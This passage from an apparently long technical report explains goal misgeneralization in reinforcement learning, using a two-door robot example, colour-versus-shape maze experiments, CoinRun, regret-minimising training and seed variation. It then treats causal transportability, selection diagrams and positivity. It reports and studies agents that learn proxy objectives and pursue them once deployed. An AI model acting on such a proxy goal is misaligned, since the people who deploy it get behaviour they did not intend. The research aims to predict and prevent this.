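In the two-door room, 64 deterministic policies, including the parcel policy and the lamp policy, earn full reward in training, so the reward doesn't determine which of the 64 a training run produces. That depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. This bias depends on the network's architecture, the training algorithm, the order of the data and the random initialization.

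A causal diagram of the room shows how the parcel, the lamp and the chosen door are related to the reward, and it would be the same for any learner. Predicting which objective a policy will acquire therefore requires a separate premise about the learner.

Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. The parcel and lamp objectives meet this condition because the same 64 policies are optimal for both. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may output any agent that is optimal in training, and the two objectives differ substantially elsewhere, the method may output an agent that pursues the wrong objective there. They don't prove how likely this is, and their result doesn't apply to a method that always happens to find the parcel policy, since that method can't output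 every optimal agent. How often training goes wrong therefore has to be measured by experiment.

In some of the recorded failures, the intended objective fit the training data less well than the learned one. Recognising the hospital improved the pneumonia network's training score, so a better learner would have been more likely to use it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish such structural failures from underspecification, where a training procedure could return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. A model with the intended behaviour may be among them, but the training data do not distinguish it from the others. D'Amour and colleagues trace this to a lack of positivity.

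Langosco and colleagues expect learners to acquire whichever objective is easier to learn, because it uses simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. For instance, an agent must collect a key before it can open each chest. This explanation is plausible, but we can't use it to predict which of two features will be easier for a particular network to learn.

### Agents that must choose between colour and shape

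Brown and Young used mazes to study which of several equally fitting objectives training selects. Each maze is an 8 × 8 grid in which every cell is a wall with probability 0.2, and the program discards any maze with unreachable squares. The agent sees a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels and moves up, down, left or right. It earns 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that does not reach it. The episode ends after 200 steps if the agent has not reached the goal.

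The goal is a cross, diamond, plus or ring, in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible goals. It stays the same throughout a training stage. If the goal is a red cross and the maze contains no other object, an agent earns the same reward whether its objective is to reach red things, crosses or red crosses.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black goals, which gave 96 more agents. They left out blue at this stage because red and blue each occupy one channel of the image, so the results should be symmetrical. These 108 agents make up the main analysis. Another 190 agents trained at some point with a distractor, a second object that earned no reward, bringing the total to 298.

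To see what the agents had learned, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added the color green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

The training reward did not determine how an agent should choose between two such objects, so its choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested whether a single score per object could summarise these choices, as Elo ratings summarise chess results. The probability of choosing A over B is then σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. They fitted each agent's scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The object with the higher score was chosen more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties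 in which the two objects' rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, in that an agent that usually chose A over B and B over C usually chose A over C as well.

Shape generally outweighed colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But the result depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had found an overall preference for colour instead, as their maze agents trained on a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. So we can't assume that a network will favour shape just because another one did.

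Earlier training also affected an agent's preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and produced little preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two goals with a shared feature could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Agents trained on a greater number of features also pursued more of the test objects.

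### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict these choices from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

1. A vector φ describes each object. It has ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest.
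2. The object's value to the agent is v = φ · Sw. Here w contains the ten latent numbers, and S, the saliency matrix, controls how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far that value spills over to other features.
3. Reaching neither object has value 0. With objects a and b in the maze, the agent reaches a with probability e^(vₐ) / (e^(vₐ) + e^(v_b) + 1).
4. To simulate a training stage with only a goal in the maze, the method computes the probability P = σ(v) of reaching the goal. It then changes w in 100 steps, each in the direction that most increases J = P + τh(P). The entropy h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so this term keeps P from approaching 1.
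5. If there is a second stage, it starts from the w that the previous stage produced.
6. An outer loop adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. This involves 57 fitted numbers, which all the agents share.

For a stage without a distractor, the direction of each step has a simple formula:

∇J = (1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

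The change in w is always along Sᵀφ, and it stops when v = 1/τ. Training to that point therefore gives

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

This is the smallest change in w that raises the goal's value to 1/τ. Other objects gain value according to their similarity to the goal, as measured by the matrix SSᵀ. In the fitted matrix, the feature strengths are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds.

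Putting the fitted numbers into the formula shows why the two red goals led to different preferences. The fitted τ is 0.698, so training raises the goal's value to 1/0.698 ≈ 1.43. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has value 0.57 and a red plus has −1.02, so the simulated agent follows shape. After training on a red diamond, a red plus has value 0.49 and a blue diamond has −0.24, so the agent follows colour.

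The formula also explains why a shared feature reduces learning about a new one. Before any training, the value of a red cross is −1.38, and training has to raise it by about 2.8. After training on a red diamond, the red cross already has a value of −0.04 because it is red, so the second stage has to add only about half as much, and crosses gain less. Brown and Young compare this to a classical model of animal conditioning, which predicts an effect called blocking, in which an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

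They compared their method with simpler versions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much predicted choices differ from observed ones and is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Method | Fitted to all agents | Tested on held-out training histories | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1513 | 0.1532 | 0.1851 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.1534 | 0.1554 | 0.2018 |
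| No spillover between features | 0.1765 | 0.1786 | 0.2069 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2073 | 0.2644 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.3679 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

Fitting a separate score for every object and every agent would reduce the error to 0.0921, so the method achieves nearly four fifths of the possible improvement over guessing. It predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs that were not near-ties, or 79.03% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Predictions based on the last stage alone were much worse than those based on the whole history. The order of the stages made little difference to the overall fit, although it had clear effects when goals shared a feature.

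Brown and Young call their setting a toy one. They used one network architecture, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two training stages, and they assumed that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. They also trained only one agent for each training history. Averaging over many histories reduces this problem, but a comparison of two or three individual agents might partly reflect chance.

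The method also needs information that designers often lack. Brown and Young estimated S by watching agents in mazes where colour and shape were separated, and they knew in advance which features to include. To use the method for the two-door room, we would first need to train similar robots and watch how they choose between a lamp and a parcel. If the lamp and the parcel always appeared together in our data, we couldn't estimate how strongly the network favours either one.

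### Features that vary rarely

When several objectives fit the training data equally well, a few examples on which they disagree would in principle break the tie. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin always at the end of a level ran past it when it was elsewhere. They trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. A share of just 2% greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Even the agents that had never seen a displaced coin missed it somewhat less often than the researchers calculated an agent would if it ignored the coin.

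Making 2% of training levels distinguishing is not always enough for training to select the intended objective. Standard training maximises average reward, to which rare levels contribute little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider rewards between 0 and 1 and training that stops at some policy within ε of the best possible average. They prove that if the share α of distinguishing training levels is no larger than ε, at least one policy within this margin is optimal for the proxy objective at deployment. That policy falls short of the best intended reward there by more than βC, where β is the share of distinguishing levels at deployment and C measures how much intended reward a policy can lose by pursuing the proxy in each of them.

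For example, if the lamp is wrong in one training room in a thousand, the lamp policy is near-optimal for any margin ε of 0.001 or more. Like Friedl and colleagues' result, the theorem shows only that the failure is possible. The proof makes no assumption about which near-optimal policies the learner tends to find.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst-case expected regret instead. A policy's regret in a level is how much less reward it earns there than the best policy would. During training, an adversary looks for the mix of levels in which the current policy has the highest regret, and the policy trains on those levels.

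The lamp policy has regret 0 wherever the lamp is right and 1 wherever it is wrong. The adversary would therefore show it only rooms with a wrong lamp, where it scores 0, however rare those rooms were originally. The parcel policy has regret 0 in every room, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training comes within 0.01 of this minimum, the policy's expected regret is at most 0.01 in every mix of rooms, including the one at deployment. This is the core of the proof that approximately minimising the worst-case regret prevents goal misgeneralization. An adversary that chose levels for low reward instead could keep choosing ones that no policy can solve, which have no regret because the best policy fails there too.

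The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce the distinguishing levels and the reward is correct in them. The simple bound also assumes that the policy's observations include everything relevant about the level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds with a mouse as the agent:

- In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner.
- In another, the cheese was usually on a dish.
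- In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed a share of about 10% to avoid goal misgeneralization in the corner and chest tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. Much longer training helped only slightly in the dish task. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task with a share of 1%, and some with far smaller shares. The most successful method stored high-regret levels and edited them to make new ones. When it could calculate the exact reward of the best policy, it generalized well in all three tasks at every share above zero.

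The regret-based methods failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare or absent, because the adversary had few or none to select and the edits in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, the method prevented goal misgeneralization even when the share of distinguishing levels was 0%.

The other difficulty was estimating regret. Outside small test environments, nobody knows the best possible reward for each level, so the practical version used the highest reward the agent had achieved on that level. In the chest task, an agent rarely earned a high reward by luck on levels with only three chests. The method therefore underestimated the regret on the levels that mattered, and the editing version did worse than ordinary training.

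These experiments give no general threshold for how often a feature must vary. A share of 2% made a large difference in CoinRun, while the corner maze required a share several times higher. The share needed depends on how serious the mistake is, how precise the training is and how strongly the learner is biased towards the proxy.

### Training runs that differ only in their random seed

The random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines a network's initial parameters and often the order or choice of its training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image classifier 50 times, each with a different seed. On ordinary test images, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so the networks seemed interchangeable. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose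 to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

They found similar differences in other kinds of model. The performance of ten networks for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. They also trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models' judgements all correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

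The same thing happens with the objectives of reinforcement learning agents. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) re-examined the maze in which Langosco and colleagues' agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed.

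Most of these agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line. But when offered the gem and a green line, many chose the line and others the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this comes from how computers store colour. A yellow object appears in both the red and green channels of an image, so an agent can learn to find it through either one. An agent that relies on the green channel can see a green line, but one that relies on the red channel cannot. In further tests on a black background, an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained just over half of the variation in how often it preferred the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56).

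Many of these agents had learned something closer to "seek what shows up in the green channel" than to "seek yellow things" or "seek lines". A person listing the possible objectives could easily miss that one. Some differences were also very rare. Among 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. A handful of training runs would probably not have revealed this preference.

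Training data that do not distinguish between two rules can still affect which one a network learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. Every question in the training data fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front and moving the main auxiliary to the front. Both rules give the same question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but they give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

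Some models also had to copy statements without changing them. All 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule when there was no copying task, or when the copied statements had their extra clause only at the end. Most runs learned the rule when the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb. Copying didn't show the models which verb to move, but it made them process sentences whose structure the correct rule depends on.

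When the training data mixed both kinds of statement, the random seed could decide the outcome. This happened even in a mixture where only 10% of the statements had the extra clause at the end. Every model was perfect on new examples of the training kind. On questions that separated the rules, some runs fluctuated throughout training and the others settled at either 0% or 100%, so an average over the seeds would not describe any of the stable models.

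Large language models may be more consistent in some respects. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers, in 50 pre-training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models from different seeds assign to the next word or word fragment. The models first became more alike and then diverged sharply. Only the larger models later became more alike again.

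These two studies measured general performance and predictions, not which of two rules training selects when both fit equally well. The classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained were also nearly identical until the images changed. Even when all the runs agree under a shift, they may share a bias towards the wrong rule, as did the 50 models trained without any examples of a clause between a subject and its verb.

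## Selection diagrams and the conditions for carrying a result to a new environment

After a training run, designers have measured the policy's reward only in the training environment. To predict its reward at deployment, they have to carry that result to an environment where the policy has not yet run. Pearl and Bareinboim developed transportability theory for carrying experimental results from one population to another.

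### Marking the mechanisms that may differ

Pearl and Bareinboim describe each population with a structural causal model, in which a function sets each variable's value from the variables with arrows into it and from background factors outside the diagram. A patient's recovery, for example, might depend on treatment and age, which are in the diagram, and on diet, which is not. Two cities can share a causal diagram but differ in these functions, or in how common the background factors are.

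A selection diagram is the shared causal diagram with extra nodes, called selection nodes and labelled S. An arrow runs from a selection node to each variable whose function or background factors might differ between the source and the target. Moving from one city to the other then means changing the value of S. If P* stands for probabilities in the target and s* for the target's value of S, then

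P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

This turns a comparison of two cities into a question about one diagram, namely whether S can make a difference to the outcome.

A researcher who leaves out the selection node for a variable assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in the source and the target. Drawing the node allows the mechanisms to differ without assuming that they do. Someone who draws a node for every variable avoids assuming that any mechanism is shared, but can then learn nothing about the target from the source. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that drawing a selection diagram takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for a single population. Similar data are not enough to justify leaving out a node, since two cities might have the same recovery rate only because younger patients offset worse hospitals in one of them.

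In the basic version of the theory, researchers have experiments and observations from the source but only observations from the target. A causal effect is transportable if these data and the selection diagram determine its value in the target, meaning that any two models that fit the diagram and the data give the same value. A transport formula computes that value from the data.

### From Los Angeles to New York

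Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the theory with a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y. Researchers want to know the effect in New York, where a third variable, Z, has a different distribution. The correct formula for the effect in New York depends on what Z is and why its distribution differs.

Suppose that Z is age and that New Yorkers are older on average. If the only selection node points to age, people of the same age respond to treatment in the same way in both cities. The researchers can therefore take the trial result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

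P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that treatment leads to recovery in 80% of people under 50 and 40% of older people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, the recovery rate there is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. If 40% of New Yorkers are under 50, the rate in New York is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56. Demographers have made this kind of adjustment, called standardization, for about a century, and the theory adds the conditions under which it is correct.

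Now suppose that neither study recorded age and that Z is language skill. Language skill has no effect on treatment or recovery, but it is related to age. In Los Angeles, 80% of people under 50 and 30% of older people score high on a language test, or 65% overall. In New York, 50% of people score high.

One explanation is that the two cities have the same mix of ages but New Yorkers acquire language skills differently. The selection node then points to language skill, and the recovery rate in New York is 0.68, as in Los Angeles. Another explanation is that skill depends on age in the same way in both cities but only 40% of New Yorkers are under 50, which also gives 50% high scores. The selection node then points to age, and the recovery rate is 0.56. The test scores are the same under both explanations, so the researchers can't use them to determine which rate is right.

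Weighting the trial results by language skill would be wrong in either case. In the Los Angeles trial, about 74% of treated people with high scores recover, compared with 56% of those with low scores. The two groups are equally common in New York, so this weighting gives about 65%. But response to treatment depends on age, and people with a given score have a different mix of ages in New York, so we can't assume that they respond as they do in Los Angeles.

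In the last example, Z is a biological marker on the causal path from treatment to outcome, such as cholesterol level in a trial of a heart drug. Here the source and target can be the same city at different times. Once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers may start selling other products that lower it, and cholesterol may then respond differently to the drug. If this is the only mechanism that changed, and no hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and their cholesterol, the formula is

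P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The weights are now the shares of each cholesterol level among people in the target who take the drug, not among everyone. Suppose 90% of treated people with low cholesterol stay healthy, compared with 50% of those with high cholesterol. If half of the people who take the drug in the target have low cholesterol, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If 30% of the target's whole population has low cholesterol, weighting by that share instead would give 0.62.

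Even here, the data alone do not determine the formula. Cholesterol among people who take the drug might have changed because different people now choose to take it, while the drug affects cholesterol as before. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that this would require a different formula, even though the observed change in P(z | x) could be the same.

### S-admissible sets and the reweighting formula

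The formulas for the three examples come from a single derivation, which depends on whether a set of variables blocks every path between the selection nodes and the outcome. A variable in the set blocks a path that passes through it, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable. If two arrows do point into a variable, the path is blocked there unless the set contains that variable or one of its effects.

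A set Z is S-admissible if, after we delete the arrows into X, Z and X together block every path from the selection nodes to Y. We delete these arrows because only chance determines who receives the treatment in a randomized trial. If Z is S-admissible and we know a person's treatment and their value of Z, also knowing which city they live in doesn't help us predict the outcome any better.

The derivation has four steps:

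1. Write the target effect using the selection variable: P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*).
2. Divide the population by the value of Z: Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*).
3. Because Z is S-admissible, remove s* from the first factor: Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*).
4. If the treatment can't affect Z, replace the second factor with the distribution of Z in the target: Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

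This gives the formula for age. For cholesterol, step 4 fails because the drug affects the marker, so the second factor remains P*(z | do(x)). If nothing confounds the drug and the marker, that factor equals P*(z | x), which researchers can observe without an experiment.

When New Yorkers differ from Los Angeles residents only in how they acquire language skills, the empty set is S-admissible. The path from the selection node to the outcome is S → skill ← age → Y. Because two arrows meet at skill, the path is blocked as long as we don't condition on skill, and the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment. Weighting by skill opens the path and introduces an error.

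Differences in who seeks treatment do not matter either. If New Yorkers are quicker to see a doctor, a selection node points to X, but deleting the arrows into X disconnects that node.

### What "not transportable" means

Some diagrams have no S-admissible set, and other ways of deriving a formula may also fail. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that determines whether a formula exists for any diagram. The procedure splits the effect into factors and takes each one from the source experiments if possible. Otherwise, it calculates the factor from observations in the target, if those are sufficient. It fails only when the diagram contains an s-hedge, a pattern in which hidden common causes connect the treatment to a group of variables that lead to the outcome, and a mechanism in that group may differ between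 the source and the target.

Bareinboim and Pearl also prove that do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions, is complete for transportability. If a causal effect is transportable, these rules and ordinary probability theory are enough to derive its transport formula, so when they can't produce a formula, none exists without further assumptions.

The proof of failure constructs two models that match on all the available data but differ in the target effect. In the smallest example, a hidden cause U affects both the treatment X and the outcome Y, and a selection node points to Y. U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X equals U unless somebody intervenes. In the source, both models set Y to 1 exactly when X and U differ, so no source experiment can distinguish the models.

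In the target, the first model sets Y to 1 only when X and U are equal, while the second always sets Y to 1. When nobody intervenes, X always equals U, so an observer sees Y = 1 every time under either model. If somebody forces X to be 1, it equals U only half the time, so the probability that Y = 1 is 0.5 in the first model and 1 in the second.

"Not transportable" therefore describes the available information, not the effect. The effect might be the same in both cities, but the data and the diagram can't establish this. An experiment in the target city would settle the question, and a stronger assumption might too.

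### The dispute over the form of mechanisms

Selection diagrams show which variables affect which, but do not restrict the form of those effects. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis, since any variable might change the effect of any other. They note that researchers can carry over more results if they assume more, for instance that two effects add up.

Anders Huitfeldt and co-authors doubted that selection diagrams help when a treatment's effect differs between groups, which is called effect heterogeneity. They had found ways of carrying effects between populations that a standard selection diagram does not reveal, and concluded that relying on the diagrams might be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". Carlos Cinelli replied on the forum LessWrong that these results depend on constraints on the function that determines the outcome. He argued that the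 results follow from the model once researchers add those constraints, and that selection diagrams then become indispensable for protecting researchers from unwarranted generalizations.

Suppose that 10% of patients in Los Angeles die without a certain drug and 28% die with it. In New York, where nobody takes the drug yet, 20% of patients die. Because the background risk differs between the cities, a selection node points to death, and the diagram gives no way to calculate what share of New York patients would die with the drug.

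Now assume the drug never saves anyone and kills a fixed share of those who would otherwise have survived, whatever their background risk. In Los Angeles, survival falls from 90% to 72%, so the drug kills one in five of these people. If it does the same in New York, survival there falls from 80% to 64%, and 36% die. Without this assumption, a researcher might add the 18-point increase in the Los Angeles death rate to New York's and predict 38%, or multiply New York's death rate by 2.8 and predict 56%. All three predictions use the same trial and differ only in their assumptions about how the drug works.

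The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what makes a diagram useful. Huitfeldt and co-authors are right that a diagram alone misses results like this one, which depend on an assumption about the form of the mechanism. Cinelli's reply is persuasive that writing this assumption into a causal model lets readers see when it would fail. For example, if the drug were more dangerous to frail patients and New York had more of them, the figure of 36% would be too low.

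### The two-door room as a selection diagram

In the two-door room, the policy is the mechanism that sets the robot's choice of door. It has the same place in the model as the mechanism that sets a patient's recovery. The selection diagram for moving from training to deployment looks like this:

| Variable | Arrows from | Selection node | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | none | No | It is still behind either door equally often |
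| Lamp | parcel | Yes | It was always over the parcel's door in training, but is there only 60% of the time at deployment |
| Floor | none | Yes | It was always grey in training, but is grey only 70% of the time at deployment |
| Door opened | parcel, lamp, floor | No | The engineers deploy the trained network without changing it |
| Reward | parcel, door opened | No | Opening the parcel's door still earns 1 |

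Each "no" could be false. The door would need a selection node if the robot kept learning after deployment, and the reward would need one if the owners began to want something other than the parcel.

Engineers can guarantee that the policy is the same function in both environments by copying the network exactly, which nobody can do with a patient's biology. But they still would not know what the function does in rooms where they have never tried it. The parcel, lamp and floor policies all fit this diagram equally well. An assumption about the policy's form could let them infer some of this untested behavior, as in Cinelli's argument. Brown and Young made such an assumption when they treated an object's value to an agent as the sum of the values of its features.

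A selection node stands for a changed mechanism, not a biased choice of data. Suppose engineers collected rooms from the deployment site and discarded every room with a misplaced lamp or a floor that wasn't grey. The training rooms would again show only the two familiar situations, although no mechanism had changed. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, treat this as a separate problem, sample selection bias. This bias can also distort other variables. If the lamp were misplaced more often when the parcel was on the left, discarding those rooms would leave too few parcels on the left.

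### Expected reward as a product of three factors

To calculate a policy's average reward at deployment, we add up its reward over all situations:

V*(π) = Σ_c Σ_a P*(c) × π(a | c) × r(c, a)

Here c is a situation, such as "parcel left, lamp right, floor blue", and a is a door. P*(c) is how often the situation occurs at deployment, π(a | c) is the probability that the policy opens door a in it, and r(c, a) is the reward that follows.

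In the selection diagram, neither the reward nor the policy has a selection node, so r and π are the same as in training. Only P*(c) changes, and it factors into P(parcel) × P*(lamp | parcel) × P*(floor) if the lamp and the floor vary independently. The engineers therefore need new data only on lamps and floors.

Rooms with the parcel on the left, the lamp on the right and a floor that isn't grey make up 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 of the rooms at deployment. In this situation, the floor policy opens the left door half the time and earns 1 when it does, which adds 0.06 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.03 to its average. The lamp policy always opens the wrong door, which adds nothing to its average. Adding up all eight situations gives the same averages as before, 0.85 for the floor policy and 0.6 for the lamp policy.

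In another building, the lamp might be over the parcel's door in 90% of rooms and the floor might be grey in only 20%. The lamp policy would then score 0.9, while the floor policy would score 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Their ranking reverses even though the policies and the reward are the same.

The formula is the same as the one for age, with the choice of policy in place of the treatment and the average reward in each kind of room in place of the recovery rate at each age. The parcel, lamp and floor together form an S-admissible set. The parcel and lamp alone do not, because a path still runs from the floor's selection node through the floor and the door to the reward. They would be enough for a policy that ignores the floor, but the network receives the floor's colour as an input, so we can't delete the arrow from the floor to the door without first knowing that the policy ignores the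 colour.

Engineers who can watch the robot at deployment have another option. The door the robot opens lies on the causal path from the policy to the reward, as cholesterol lies on the path from the drug to heart disease. Together, the parcel's location and the door opened block every path from the selection nodes to the reward, so the engineers can record both and calculate the average reward without measuring it. This works only after the robot has been put to use, when mistakes may already be harmful.

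To make the prediction beforehand, they need to know π(a | c) in every situation that will occur, and they saw only two of the eight in training.

### Using source data to rule out actions

Some decisions do not require an exact prediction. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, study a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and observes the reward. Each action sets some variables in a causal diagram to chosen values. The agent also has data from other environments, and selection nodes mark the mechanisms that may differ from those in the target environment.

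Park and Lee write an action's expected reward in the target as a sum of products, much like the three-factor formula. Each factor covers one group of mechanisms linked by hidden common causes. The agent can take a factor from any source where those mechanisms are the same as in the target, provided the source data determine that factor. Different factors can come from different sources, so a source can be useful even if it differs from the target in other ways. For example, a laboratory might control a biological variable that doctors can't set directly, and its results could still help predict the effect of a treatment doctors can give.

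If no source determines a factor exactly, the data may still put limits on it. Park and Lee call this partial transportability. Their follow-up, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026), corrects parts of the earlier theory and replaces its experimental results. In one of its examples, the agent can set two variables, A and B, to 0 or 1, and the reward is also 0 or 1. In the source, experimenters set B and recorded A and the reward. The mechanism that sets A may differ in the target.

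When the experimenters set B to 0, A was 1 and the reward was 1 in 83.25% of cases. Forcing A to be 1 would have changed nothing in those cases, so setting A to 1 and B to 0 must earn at least 0.8325 on average. When they set B to 1, A was 0 and the reward was 1 in 29.65% of cases, and A was 1 in another 49.75%. Even if forcing A to be 0 had produced a reward in all the cases where A was 1, the average would be at most 0.2965 + 0.4975 = 0.794. The agent can therefore rule out setting A to 0 and B to 1 without trying it.

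These limits hold in the target because the agent sets A itself, and setting A replaces the only mechanism that may differ. If the agent sets only B, that mechanism still operates, and the source data give no useful limits.

| Action | Lower limit | True average reward | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set B = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Keep |
| Set B = 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 1 | Keep |
| Set A = 0, B = 0 | 0.1675 | 1 | 1 | Keep |
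| Set A = 0, B = 1 | 0.2965 | 0.545 | 0.794 | Rule out |
| Set A = 1, B = 0 | 0.8325 | 1 | 1 | Keep |
| Set A = 1, B = 1 | 0.2935 | 0.59 | 0.796 | Rule out |

Park and Lee measured the reward the agent lost over 10,000 rounds compared with always choosing the best action, averaged over 1,000 runs. Ruling out the two actions reduced the loss from 38.1 to 13.0 with the same learning rule. In a larger problem, using the source data to reduce the number of actions from seven to four lowered the loss from 74.1 to 32.2.

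In a third problem, the source data ruled out no actions. The agent lost 63.8 without the limits. It lost 121.7 when it only capped its optimistic estimates of each action's reward at the upper limits, partly because capping can make a good action and a bad one look equally promising. It lost 55.4 when it also used the limits to judge how much the rewards could vary. Correct information from a source can therefore slow learning if the agent uses it badly.

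In all three tests, the simulated source and target had identical parameters, although the agent had to allow for differences. The agent also knew the diagram and the exact source probabilities. The tests therefore show how much valid limits can help, but they don't cover an actual change of environment, a mistaken diagram or a small dataset.

The method also checks that every condition in a formula occurs with positive probability in the source. If one does not, it discards the formula. If no usable formula remains, the method establishes only that the average reward lies between 0 and 1.

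## Why a feature that never varied defeats the transport formula

Park and Lee discard formulas with conditions missing from the source because transport formulas depend on positivity, the assumption that every situation that can occur in the target also has a positive probability in the source. If z stands for the variables in the formula, then

P(z) > 0 whenever P*(z) > 0

The assumption works in only one direction. Results from a trial of adults of all ages can inform treatment at a clinic for people over 70, but applying results from a trial of people over 70 to all adults requires further assumptions.

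A training constant that changes at deployment violates positivity. To estimate the factor π(a | c) in the formula for deployment reward, engineers would compute the share of training rooms with situation c in which the robot opened door a. No training room had the lamp over the wrong door, so for that situation the share is zero divided by zero.

A situation can also be missing by chance, which *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) calls a stochastic positivity violation. If the lamp is wrong in one room in a thousand, the probability that 500 training rooms include no such room is 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. Training on more rooms would solve that problem. But if whoever hangs the lamp always puts it over the parcel's door, adding rooms will never produce one where the lamp is wrong.

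### A formula without the data to fill it in

A causal diagram gives no warning of this problem, because it shows which variables affect which and not which values occurred. Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem*, give an example very close to the lamp and the parcel. X₁ affects an outcome Y₁, and X₂ affects an outcome Y₂. One hidden cause sets both X₁ and X₂, and another affects both outcomes. For this diagram, do-calculus gives a formula for what happens when somebody sets X₁ and X₂:

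P(y₁, y₂ | do(x₁, x₂)) = P(y₁ | x₁, x₂) P(y₂ | y₁, x₁, x₂)

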